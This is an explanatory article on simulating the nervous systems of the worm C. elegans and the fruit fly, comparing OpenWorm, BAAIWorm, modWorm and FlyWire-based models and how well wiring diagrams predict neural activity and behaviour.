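# BAAIWorm, FlyWire and Other Models of the Worm and the Fly after OpenWorm

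## What does emulating an animal require, and how far has OpenWorm got?

Whole-brain emulation means simulating a particular nervous system so that the simulation does what the animal's brain does, by the same mechanisms. Most practical work so far concerns the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which has about 140,000 neurons in its brain. OpenWorm, an open-source volunteer project, set out in 2011 to build a simulated worm and has not finished. Sceptics of brain emulation often cite this as a reason not to expect emulations of larger animals. The State of Brain Emulation Report, a 2025 survey of the field, phrases their complaint as "still no convincing digital worm".

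Other groups have meanwhile built a more detailed model of the worm, recorded activity across the worm's brain, mapped the whole brain of an adult fly and connected fly circuits to simulated bodies. Judging that work requires some vocabulary and a baseline for comparison.

### Emulation and imitation

The survey's executive summary, posted online as *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, defines a brain emulation as a computational model that aims to match a brain's biological components and its internal, causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Matching causal dynamics is demanding. If killing one neuron stops the animal from backing away from a touch, deleting the same neuron from the emulation should have the same effect. The definition allows a choice of detail because nobody intends to track every molecule. According to OpenWorm's *Frequently Asked Questions*,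 how much detail is enough remains an open question even for the worm.

An imitation only has to move correctly. OpenWorm's *Project Background* gives the simplest example. A worm bends in roughly a sine wave, so a programmer can write a sine function and get something that crawls. This fails as soon as the worm has to turn around. Newer imitations are harder to recognize as imitations because they use a trained neural network instead of a sine function.

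In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used the worm's wiring diagram to control a simulated fly. Signals from 148 sensors, which measured the angles of the fly's legs and body and how fast they were changing, went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into torque commands for 42 actuators in the six legs. The team trained only this network, using deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, to match the recorded joint movements of real walking flies. The simulated fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, even though the wiring diagram came from an animal with no legs.

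So realistic walking is no evidence that the wiring inside a model is right. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. They did not run that comparison, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked for it. Two reviewers also noted that worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a usable rhythm. The missing experiment is a rewired control, which repeats the simulation, including the training, on a network with shuffled connections. If the shuffled network does as well, the result does not depend on the animal's wiring.

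Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) wrote in *OpenWorm* that behaving identically to the worm was "necessary, but not sufficient" for their model. They argued that a black box that moved like a worm would have limited scientific value, because biologists could not relate their laboratory measurements to anything inside it.

### What a whole-animal model needs

A model of a whole animal needs the wiring, the properties of the neurons and synapses, a body with senses and muscles, and an environment for the body to act in.

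Anatomists map an animal's wiring by cutting its nervous system into extremely thin slices, photographing each one with an electron microscope and tracing every neuron from image to image. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. John White and colleagues published the worm's in 1986. The images also show each neuron's shape and, in the worm, its gap junctions, where current passes directly between two neurons in proportion to the difference in their voltages. Fly connectomes often lack gap junctions.

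Electron microscopy does not measure a synapse's sign (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron), strength or time course. Modellers usually infer the sign from the neurotransmitter and estimate strength from the number of synapses, as Brunton and colleagues did. Both inferences can be wrong, because the same transmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on the receptor, and two synapses that look alike may differ in strength.

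The neurons have properties of their own, chiefly their ion channels, the pores that let charge in and out and so determine how a cell responds to input. Measuring these usually requires an electrode on the individual cell, and few people have done this even in the worm. OpenWorm's *DD010* (2026), the design document for testing the simulation, lists about seven of the 128 neuron classes as having recordings good enough to check a model cell against. About 13 more have partial data.

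How much of this matters depends on the model neuron. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has a single voltage. Inputs push it up or down, charge leaks away, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. This takes little computation, and most fly models use it or something close to it. A multicompartment neuron consists of connected segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, so different parts of one cell can do different things, as they sometimes do in real neurons. Szigeti and colleagues note that in a worm neuron called RIA, calcium signals in separate parts of the cell encode head movement. A model with one voltage per neuron would lose these separate signals.

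Most worm neurons do not spike. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly and their synapses transmit graded signals, so integrate-and-fire models fit them poorly. Some neurons, such as the AWA smell neurons, do fire all-or-none spikes.

A wiring diagram does not show all the communication between cells. In extrasynaptic signalling, molecules such as neuropeptides spread beyond the synapse and act on any cell with the right receptor. The worm makes more than 250 neuropeptides, and biologists know little about what most of them do to neurons. Dopamine can also act at a distance, and a real worm uses a dopamine circuit to change its crawling speed when it finds food. Szigeti and colleagues conceded that their simulation had no dopamine and so could not do this, even with accurate wiring.

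Two laboratory methods fill part of the gap. In calcium imaging, neurons are genetically modified to carry a fluorescent marker that brightens as calcium rises inside an active cell. A microscope can then follow many neurons at once, though the signal changes more slowly than their voltage. Optogenetics uses light to switch chosen neurons, also genetically modified, on or off. By combining the two, an experimenter can activate one neuron and watch which others respond. In *The embodied brain*, a review of models that join brains to bodies, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) point out that existing methods perturb either a small number of neurons or whole regions and cell types. Testing how a whole network behaves would require stimulating many neurons in precise patterns, which is mostly not yet possible.

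An animal's movements change what its body senses from the environment, and this shapes its next movements. A closed-loop simulation reproduces this cycle, while an open-loop one sends commands to the muscles without sensory feedback. Wang-Chen and Ramdya report that many body models consist of rigid parts without detailed muscles or sense organs. Modellers often treat the force that each actuator produces as an adjustable number because it is so hard to measure. Where there are no data, programmers write a rule to replace something the nervous system or body would do.

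All of this gets harder as the nervous system gets larger. The fly's brain has roughly 500 times as many neurons as the worm's entire nervous system, and the fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has in total.

### OpenWorm as the baseline

OpenWorm's history page lists earlier worm simulations begun in Oregon around 1997, in Tokyo around 1998 and in Hiroshima around 2004. The first two never got past early publications. OpenWorm added open collaboration and an unusually physical approach to simulating the worm, implemented in two main pieces of software.

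The first, c302, turns the wiring diagram into equations for the nervous system. It can build the same network from integrate-and-fire neurons, from multicompartment neurons or from several things in between. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026), the design document for the neural model, sets the default. Each neuron is a sphere with one voltage, V, which changes according to

C × dV/dt = I(channels) + I(synapses) + I(gap junctions) + I(external)

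Here C is the cell's capacity to store charge, and each I is a current. The last term is current that the programmers inject. Synapses are graded, so the receiving cell's input rises smoothly with the sending cell's voltage. The model is severely simplified. All 302 neurons share the same four ion channels, and every chemical synapse has the same baseline conductance, 0.09 nanosiemens, so the simulated neurons differ almost only in their connections. The channels' behaviour comes from a model of worm muscle because recordings from neurons were scarce.

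The body simulator, Sibernetic, represents the worm and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles: some 50,000 for the fluid inside the worm, 40,000 for the elastic body wall and 10,000 for surfaces around it. Springs connect the elastic particles. When calcium rises in a simulated muscle cell, the springs in that patch of body wall stiffen and the body bends. Palyanov and Khayrulin (2026), in *DD001*, the design document for the body, compare its output in 2018 with measurements from real worms:

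| | Simulated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling speed (mm/s) | 0.13–0.15 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Crawling frequency (Hz) | 0.36–0.37 | 0.3–0.8 |
| Crawling wavelength (mm) | 0.62–0.72 | 0.65 |
| Swimming speed (mm/s) | 0.26–0.41 | 0.29 ± 0.03 |
| Swimming frequency (Hz) | 1.76–1.83 | 1.74 ± 0.16 |

These numbers are good, but they are evidence only about the body. OpenWorm's body tests can take muscle activity from a fixed file, without a nervous system, so good movement in these tests does not show that the worm's neurons would produce that muscle activity.

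In 2018, a c302 circuit of 39 neurons sent alternating waves of muscle activation from head to tail, the pattern a worm needs to crawl forwards. The modellers supplied the rhythm from outside the circuit, by injecting regular pulses of current into two motor neurons at the front of the body and driving the head muscles directly with an oscillating current. Real worms also sense their own bodies bending, which helps carry the wave towards the tail. The model lacked this sense, so the modellers added excitatory links between neighbouring motor neurons to stand in for it.

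In *OpenWorm*, an overview by the project's own members, Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) acknowledged the model's limits. The neurons' starting activity was "set manually". Signals ran from c302 to Sibernetic but not back, so the simulated neurons received no feedback from the body. The wiring could drive the body, but the level of detail was "inadequate for biological research".

Eight years later the core is much the same. OpenWorm's roadmap (2026) describes a model with 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles and a one-way link from neurons to body. The standard coupled run simulates 15 milliseconds. One full bend takes nearly three seconds at the simulated crawling frequency, so the run covers about 0.5% of one cycle.

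OpenWorm's design documents call for simulated speed, wavelength, frequency and amplitude to fall within 15% of measured worm movement. The roadmap presents a version of this target as already achieved, but it is best read as a goal. The claim apparently rests on the 15-millisecond runs, which are far too short to show a crawling frequency. It may instead rest on longer runs, such as the one in the five-second example film that came with an earlier release, or on the 2018 results for the body. Either way, the same roadmap describes the software for comparing simulated with real movement as broken, and DD002 marks several of the scripts for that comparison as still to be created.

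The schedule has also slipped. OpenWorm planned an automated testing system for June 2026, distinct classes of neuron for September and a worm that responds to touch for December. The roadmap still marks the testing system and the touch response as "proposed" and the neuron classes as "ready to start". Two maintainer posts that the project considers critical, for integration and validation, are vacant. Work continues elsewhere, notably on a toolbox that gathers the worm's various connectomes in one place.

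Some of the delay is organisational, so not all of it counts against brain emulation. In 2018 OpenWorm had just over 90 contributors in 16 countries and no central source of funding, and a project like that can stall for reasons unrelated to neuroscience. The missing recordings count more, because more programmers would not supply them. OpenWorm next plans to estimate channel properties from gene activity, starting from the channel models in BAAIWorm, a worm simulation that another group published in 2024.

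### Four questions to ask of any model

Video is a poor guide to any of these simulations. Four questions do better, and OpenWorm's 2018 crawling circuit shows how they work.

1. **What did the modellers measure?** For OpenWorm, the wiring, along with electrical currents in muscle that stand in for those in neurons.
2. **What did they fit, and to which data?** A model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost anything its makers tune it on, so the real test is data they held back. OpenWorm mostly borrowed its values or set them uniformly, and plans to fit individual synapses later.
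3. **What did they write by hand?** The crawling rhythm, the drive to the head muscles and the substitute for the worm's sense of its own bending.
4. **Did they run a rewired control?** None of the test tiers in OpenWorm's validation plan includes one. The nearest thing is a tier that asks whether silencing or removing neurons changes behaviour in the direction seen in real worms, with a pass mark of 70%. For now that tier is only advisory.

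## How does BAAIWorm make a simulated worm crawl towards food?

In OpenWorm, signals travel only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm also sends signals from the body back to the neurons. A worm needs this feedback to find food, because it navigates by sensing how a chemical's concentration changes as it moves. Lei Ma's team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Peking University published BAAIWorm in December 2024. The team had shown an early version, MetaWorm, at BAAI's 2022 conference. Xinhua (2022) reported that it had 106 detailed neurons and could already move towards a chemical target. The published model has 136 neurons, and its code now uses the name MetaWorm only for the body and its surroundings.

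*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) traces BAAIWorm's neuron shapes, synapse dynamics and 3D body to OpenWorm. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* labels BAAIWorm "key related work".

### One trip round the loop

The simulated worm lies in a three-dimensional fluid containing a gradient of food. The food concentration is the input to its sensory neurons, and their activity spreads to the rest of the network through synapses and gap junctions. Every neuron is a multicompartment model with segments less than two micrometres long, and the network uses 14 types of ion channel. By comparison, OpenWorm's default neuron is a single sphere with four types of ion channel.

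The network's output controls 96 muscles. They are arranged in four rows of 24 to keep the computation symmetrical, according to *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from Peking University's National Biomedical Imaging Center. The muscles pull on a soft body made of 3,341 tetrahedra, small four-faced blocks that change shape under force. OpenWorm simulates the surroundings particle by particle, whereas BAAIWorm applies simplified thrust and drag forces to the body's surface. This leaves out some physics, but the body simulation runs in real time at 30 frames per second. Once the body moves, the food concentration around it changes, and the cycle starts again.

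The simulated worm zigzags towards the food, as real worms do. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this a reproduction of the worm's food-seeking, though they give no figure for how closely the path matches a real one. The demonstration included with the code does not show this behaviour, because it is open-loop.

### What the team measured and what it tuned

The neuron shapes, the map of connections and some of the electrical properties come from real worms. The team checked its model cells against electrode recordings from five neurons, chosen to represent sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons. It gave the other 131 the settings of neurons with similar functions. This improves on OpenWorm's identical neurons, but it still extrapolates a lot from five cells.

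The team optimised the connection strengths by repeatedly running the network, comparing its activity with calcium imaging of real worms, and adjusting the connections. The optimiser could also make a synapse excitatory or inhibitory, whatever its neurotransmitter would suggest. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, also fitted the signs of the connections, because many connections in the worm's crawling circuit combine excitatory and inhibitory receptors. However, fitting the signs as well as the strengths leaves more to determine.

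Training also sets the link from neurons to muscles. The instructions in the *BAAIWorm* code repository include a separate step headed "Train the neural network to control the body". Brunton and colleagues got a simulated fly to walk using a worm's wiring diagram by training only the step between the neurons and the legs. So although BAAIWorm uses the right animal's wiring, good crawling could depend more on the trained link than on the network behind it.

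### Why matching correlations leaves the causes open

The optimiser's published target was a table of correlations, which measure how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Zanichelli and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.076. The square root of that is about 0.28, which is how far a typical simulated correlation is from the recorded one. Whether that is good depends on the size of the recorded correlations. If they were typically about 0.28 in size, a model that set every correlation to zero would score just as well.

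Even a perfect match would leave the causes undetermined. Suppose neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.8. At least three circuits could produce it:

| Circuit | Correlation | Effect on B of silencing A | Effect on A of silencing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 0.8 | Activity falls | None |
| B drives A | 0.8 | None | Activity falls |
| C drives both | 0.8 | None | None |

Suppose every signal has a variance of 1, and n is random noise. If A drives B, then B = 0.8A + 0.6n gives a correlation of 0.8. If B drives A, swapping the letters gives the same correlation. If C drives both, then A = 0.89C + 0.45n₁ and B = 0.89C + 0.45n₂, with independent noise in each, and the correlation is 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.8 again. Someone who only watches A and B cannot tell from this number which circuit produced it, but could find out by silencing each neuron in turn.

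The wiring diagram rules out some possibilities, since the model need not include a synapse where anatomists found none. But in the circuits that control crawling, many neurons connect to each other in both directions or through a third cell, and gap junctions can pass current either way, so more than one of the three explanations often remains possible.

Real recordings add another difficulty, because the activity of many worm neurons rises and falls together. In the data that Morrison and Young used, neurons that promote forward crawling correlate strongly with one another and negatively with those that promote reversing. Much of the correlation table for these neurons therefore reflects which way the worm is moving. Morrison and Young reproduced the pattern with a model of 15 neurons, each described by one equation, using the recorded activity of 112 others as input. If a model that simple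 can match the pattern, a match is weak evidence that BAAIWorm's detailed neurons and fitted connections are right.

The BAAIWorm code can also fit the activity traces themselves, a stricter target because it includes timing. Fitting the traces would help, but probably not enough. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters, and they call for experiments that perturb chosen neurons.

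Ma's team found that removing neurites (the thin branches that carry a neuron's connections), synapses or gap junctions from the model disrupted activity across the network and impaired forward movement. This shows that the simulated crawling depends on the connections, but not that the connections are correct. The team had tuned the network with all its parts in place, and removing a large part of any tuned system would probably disrupt it, even if its wiring were random. A better test would compare the model with a rewired version that had been through all the same fitting and training. Neither Zanichelli and colleagues nor the National Biomedical Imaging Center mentions such a test.

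### How much of a worm it is

The published model has 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, or 45%. The National Biomedical Imaging Center wrongly describes it as simulating "the entire 302-neuron C. elegans neural system". Zanichelli and colleagues list the full network among the work still to do, and they reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of an animal's neurons.

BAAIWorm also has only one behaviour. Real worms reverse, pause, turn sharply, sleep and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm. The model's senses are simplified, and it has no neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues find that every worm simulation leaves them out.

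The National Biomedical Imaging Center quotes praise for BAAIWorm from Padraig Gleeson of University College London, who has worked on the same problem for years. Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, in *Research Projects and Datasets*, identifies him as a member of OpenWorm and one of the paper's reviewers. Gleeson calls the work "impressive" for consolidating what biologists know of the worm's anatomy and physiology into one model, and says that its parts "fit together into a coherent picture". He praises the integration, but does not say that the fitted connections match a worm's or that the model is an emulation.

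Liu, Zheng and Wang (2026) go further in *From small brains to smart machines* and say the model can replace some time-consuming experiments on live worms. That seems premature, because to replace an experiment, a model has to predict what happens when someone interferes with the animal, and the tests above did not check that neuron by neuron. Another worm model has made such a prediction, which its makers tested in live worms.

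### modWorm and the case for not fitting

Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, took nearly the opposite approach. Their model, modWorm, includes all 279 neurons of the somatic nervous system. The neurons it leaves out are mainly those of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. Its neurons are much simpler than BAAIWorm's, with one voltage each and no branches. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, multiplied by a constant for that type of connection. Synapses that use glutamate or acetylcholine are excitatory, and those that use GABA are inhibitory.

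The model consists of seven replaceable modules. Three simulate the neurons' internal dynamics, their gap junctions and their chemical synapses. Three more turn neural activity into muscle calcium, calcium into force, and force into the posture of a flat, flexible rod in fluid. The last feeds the forces on the body back to the neurons, as a stand-in for the worm's sense of its own movement. The link to the muscles is a fixed map from experiments, so it needed no training.

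The team tuned the stimulation in what it calls a base model without parameter fitting, though it did not fit the individual neurons and synapses. It searched for the currents that made the worm travel furthest, and settled on 0.7 nanoamps into the PLM touch neurons and 1.3 into the AVB interneurons for forward crawling. Although these currents are constant, the motor neurons oscillate with a period of about 1.8 seconds and the worm crawls. The network itself produces this rhythm, which OpenWorm's modellers had to inject. Stimulating a different set of neurons makes the worm crawl backwards. When body feedback is switched on, with a delay of about half a second, crawling continues after the stimulus fades.

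Short pulses of current produce more complicated behaviour. When the team stimulated the front touch neurons, ALM and AVM, for two seconds during forward crawling, the worm stopped and backed away. Pulses to the RIV motor neurons turned it by about 90 degrees, unless the team had first removed the SMDV neurons.

The strongest evidence comes from simulated ablations, in which the modellers delete chosen neurons. Kim and colleagues repeated 20 ablation scenarios from published touch experiments, and the results qualitatively matched those from live worms in 19. Deleting random pairs of neurons had no effect on average, so the results depended on which neurons were missing. The model also produced the surprising prediction that a worm could barely crawl forwards after a touch on the tail without AVA, a pair of neurons that biologists had traditionally classed as commanding backward movement.

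The team then destroyed AVA in live worms. Their average speed after the touch was 19 micrometres per second, compared with 13 in the simulation without AVA and 142 in the intact simulation. Of 26 worms, 16 spontaneously moved backwards for at least a second, as did the simulation in about half its runs. Other researchers had already suggested that AVA helps with forward movement. But this kind of test can distinguish between the circuits in the table above, and the model passed it even though nobody had fitted its synapses to behaviour.

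Kim and colleagues also tried fitting. They tuned individual connection strengths until the worm's postures during forward crawling matched those of real worms more closely, reducing the error from 5.8% to 1.9%. But when they stimulated the neurons for backward crawling, the fitted worm went forwards, and the error was 14.6%, up from 4.8% before fitting. The fitted connections reproduced forward crawling better but did not match the real animal's. BAAIWorm may not have the same problem, because its optimiser worked on neural activity instead of posture, but this can't be tested because the model has only one behaviour.

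modWorm has large gaps of its own. The base model does nothing until someone stimulates it or pushes its body, and it has no neuropeptides. It does not sense its surroundings either, although an extension now adds this. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington doctoral thesis, describes a version in which oxygen levels drive the neurons and the worm avoids high concentrations, as real worms do.

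### The three models side by side

| | OpenWorm's 2018 crawling circuit | BAAIWorm | modWorm's base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Wiring; muscle currents in place of neural ones | Wiring; neuron shapes; electrical recordings from five neurons; calcium imaging | Wiring; transmitter types; map from neurons to muscles |
| Fitted | Little | Connection strengths and signs; link to the muscles | Stimulus currents; feedback delay |
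| Written by hand | Rhythm; head movement; substitute for body sense | Simplified senses, thrust and drag | Choice and timing of stimuli; uniform neuron properties; form of the body feedback |
| Rewired control | No | None reported | No, but random ablations |

modWorm is the easiest place to run the missing control, because its users can exchange the wiring without rebuilding the rest. Kim and colleagues have already done this once with real data. Replacing an older connectome with a more complete one from 2019 cut the average posture error from 13.1% to 5.6%. By contrast, more realistic ion channels in two neurons raised the error slightly, to 14.8%, and an extra type of synaptic receptor left it almost unchanged, at 12.8%. So the details of the wiring do seem to matter. A set of shuffled connectomes, each with its own search for the best stimulus currents, would show how much of the crawling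 depends on the worm's particular wiring.

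## How well do the worm's and the fly's wiring diagrams predict neural activity?

Crawling is an indirect test of a wiring diagram, because the trained or hand-written parts of a model can make up for errors in the network. A more direct test is to stimulate the same neuron in the animal and in a model built from the wiring, then compare the responses. Biologists have done this across most of the worm's head. In the fly, they have tested a model of almost the whole brain, but mainly on feeding and grooming.

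### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

For whole-brain calcium imaging of the worm, biologists put the fluorescent marker in each neuron's nucleus. A microscope moves its plane of focus up and down through the head, and software tracks the brightness of each nucleus. The resulting activity traces don't show which neuron is which, so many laboratories use NeuroPAL, a genetic modification that adds markers of several colours. A person then compares each nucleus's colour, position and size with an atlas. Some neurons remain hard to tell apart, especially where they crowd together.

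In one of the first comparisons of the worm's connectome with recorded neural activity, Eviatar Yemini's team, which introduced the colour map in 2021, found no correlation, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. But the recordings were passive, like those used to fit BAAIWorm, so they could not show which neuron was driving which.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated neurons as well as recording them. Their worms also carried a light-sensitive protein in every neuron. They held each worm still but awake for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a neuron-sized spot of laser light at a different neuron, in mostly random order, and recorded the others. From 113 worms, they got data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head.

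In 1,310 of these pairs (6%), stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The team calls such pairs functionally connected, whatever route the signal takes. The true number is higher, because the test was strict and the results for many pairs were inconclusive. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory. This is probably also an underestimate, since a drop in activity can be detected only in a neuron that was already active.

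### What the wiring missed

The wiring partly predicted these responses. Directly wired neurons were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs met a criterion for having no functional connection that was as strict as the one for having a connection.

Signals also travel by indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, taking connection strengths from the connectome, signs from gene expression, and timing from common assumptions. Pairs of neurons with large simulated responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the simulation predicted the size of each response very badly. Its R² (where 1 is perfect) was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements helped, but the agreement remained poor.

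Part of the gap comes from extrasynaptic signalling. The team repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other transmitters outside synapses. The mutants' responses matched the wiring somewhat better. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few, weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, stimulating RID activated three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

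A wider search found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and functionally unconnected in the mutants. They make up only about 4% of the 1,310, but this method would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses. Signals between them were about as fast as the others, so neuropeptides do more than slowly adjust the worm's overall state.

Randi and colleagues then tried to predict which neurons are active together when nobody stimulates them. Synapse counts alone predicted this poorly, and the wiring-based simulation did somewhat better. The measured responses did best, particularly when the team used them to simulate the effects of driving six selected neurons. The team chose those six because they gave the best match, which makes the result look a little better than it should. However, the team allowed the same selection for the wiring-based simulation, which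 did best with every neuron driven.

The engineered worms crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their signalling may differ too. Responses also varied between worms and between repeats in the same worm, sometimes in sign.

*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compared the overall structure of the worm's wiring with that of its functional connections. A clustering algorithm divided the 188 head neurons into 20 communities by their wiring and six by their functional connections. The two groupings had a similarity score of 0.105, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The one clear match was the pharynx, which has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. The number of synaptic partners a neuron had was also only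 weakly correlated with its number of functional partners (a correlation of 0.22).

This is less damaging to the wiring diagram than it sounds, because the functional network would differ from it in shape even if every signal travelled through synapses. If A excites B and B excites C, the functional network contains a link from A to C even when no synapse joins them directly. Dvali and colleagues give this as one explanation for the difference, along with extrasynaptic signalling and synapses that may be inactive. Their result is a good reason not to judge a neuron's importance by counting its partners in a connectome, but it doesn't settle whether a simulation of the wiring can work.

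### Keeping the wiring and fitting the strengths

The best evidence that a wiring diagram can predict neural activity comes from the same Princeton laboratory. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues describe a simple model in which each neuron's activity depends on a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, plus noise. A weight can be non-zero only where anatomists have found a synapse. The team fitted the weights to recordings from the stimulation experiments, then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the responses with those of worms left out of the fitting.

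The model's predictions of the held-out responses reached 92% of the ceiling set by how reproducible those responses were across worms. If the average responses in two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, for example, a model at 92% of that ceiling would reach 0.46. No model can be expected to match the worms much better than they match one another, so 92% is very good, but it does not mean that the model explains 92% of the worm's activity.

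Creamer's team also ran a control that the crawling models lack, testing models with the same number of connections in shuffled places. These did much worse. Adding connections that are absent from the connectome brought no improvement. Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, had already found that a model restricted to the real wiring predicted the activity of withheld neurons better than an unrestricted one. So the wiring diagram holds a lot of information about neural activity, provided that the connection strengths are fitted to measured activity.

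Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", while Creamer said that extrasynaptic signalling may still be very important for any individual connection. A model with only synaptic connections can't explain why 53 pairs of neurons lose their responses in mutants that can't release neuropeptides normally. When it correctly predicts those responses in normal worms, it presumably sends the signal along the wrong route. That is fine for forecasting activity, but an emulation has to get the route right as well. Testing the fitted model against the mutants, pair by pair, would show how often this happens.

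More data would help, and existing data are scattered. *Homogenized C. elegans Neural Activity and Connectivity Data* (2024) combines data from 11 imaging experiments that used different formats and recorded different subsets of neurons. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) argue that pooling is not enough because the datasets are too small for a model of the whole worm, and the wiring, molecules and activity were measured in different animals. When a model fails, it is hard to know whether its equations are wrong or the recorded worm differed from the worm in the wiring diagram.

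One proposal is to collect every kind of data from the same worm, and to repeat this with many worms. Experimenters would first stimulate neurons, singly and in groups, while imaging the others. They would then preserve the worm and map its wiring and molecules with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. To check the resulting model, they would remove an ion channel or stimulate a neuron in both the model and a live worm.

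Stimulating neurons in groups matters because neurons may respond to two inputs together in ways that single stimuli do not reveal. The worm has 45,451 possible pairs of neurons. At Randi and colleagues' pace of one stimulus every 30 seconds, testing each pair once would take about 380 hours and some 570 worms, which is a big project but not an unreasonable one. Testing every group of three would take a hundred times as long, so experimenters would have to choose which groups to test.

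### FlyWire

Nothing on this scale is close to being done for the fly, but its wiring diagram is now available. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes FlyWire, a connectome of one adult female's brain. Another group had already sliced the brain and photographed it with an electron microscope. The FlyWire team realigned the images and used software to trace every neuron, and people then corrected the software's mistakes. Fly laboratories started with the neurons that interested them, and central teams at Princeton and Cambridge corrected most of the others, with help from volunteers.

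FlyWire's map contains 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses between them and more than 8,400 cell types. Software located the synapses and predicted each one's neurotransmitter from the images. Where FlyWire overlaps with an earlier map of part of a fly's brain, the strong connections and the numbers of cells of each type largely agree, so one fly's wiring is a reasonable guide to another's. But the main neurons of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, vary a lot between flies.

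FlyWire does not include gap junctions or the ventral nerve cord. Without the cord, the descending neurons are incomplete, and nobody can use this map alone to follow a command from the brain to the legs.

### A model of the fly brain with one free number

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a working simulation from FlyWire with very little added. They used an earlier version of the map with 127,400 usable neurons. According to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, most of the neurons missing from that version were light-sensing cells.

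Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Its voltage v rests at −52 millivolts (mV), and its incoming synaptic drive g, also in millivolts, rests at zero. With time in milliseconds (ms), they change according to

20 × dv/dt = g − (v + 52)

5 × dg/dt = −g

The first equation pulls the voltage towards a level set by the drive, with a time constant of 20 ms. The second makes the drive fade, with a time constant of 5 ms. When another neuron spikes, its effect arrives 1.8 ms later and changes g by

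w = ± 0.275 mV × number of synapses

If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms.

The sign of w comes from the neuron's predicted transmitter. Neurons that use GABA or glutamate inhibit their targets, and all others excite them. The value 0.275 is the only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis to feed, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other parameter values came from earlier fly studies.

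Suppose a neuron makes 100 excitatory synapses onto a resting neighbour and spikes once. The drive jumps by 27.5 mV, but it fades before the slower voltage can catch up. Solving the two equations gives a rise in voltage, t milliseconds after the spike arrives, of

(27.5 / 3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

The neighbour's response to a single spike peaks after about 9 ms at 4.3 mV, short of the 7 mV needed to fire. Two such neurons spiking together would add 8.7 mV and fire the neighbour. Two spikes from the same neuron 10 ms apart would also fire it, since more than 3 mV of the first response remains when the second peaks. A neuron would need about 162 synapses onto the neighbour to fire it with a single spike.

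### How good were the predictions?

The team first tested whether the wiring mattered. With the real connection weights, sugar input at 100 Hz made MN9 fire in every simulation. With shuffled weights, MN9 fired in only one of 100. The shuffling does control for the wiring, but the test was easy to pass because the team had tuned the free parameter to make the real network respond to this same input. The team does not describe retuning the parameter for the shuffled networks.

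A harder test used 106 types of neuron from the brain region that controls feeding. The team activated each type with light in living flies and checked whether the flies extended the proboscis segment that MN9 moves. They compared the results with those from activating the same type at 50 Hz in the model.

| | Flies extended the segment | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
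| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

With activation at 50 Hz, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with only one false positive, which would have been very unlikely by chance. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types overall, or 95%, but predicting no extension for every type would have scored 87%. Activation at 200 Hz added five false positives.

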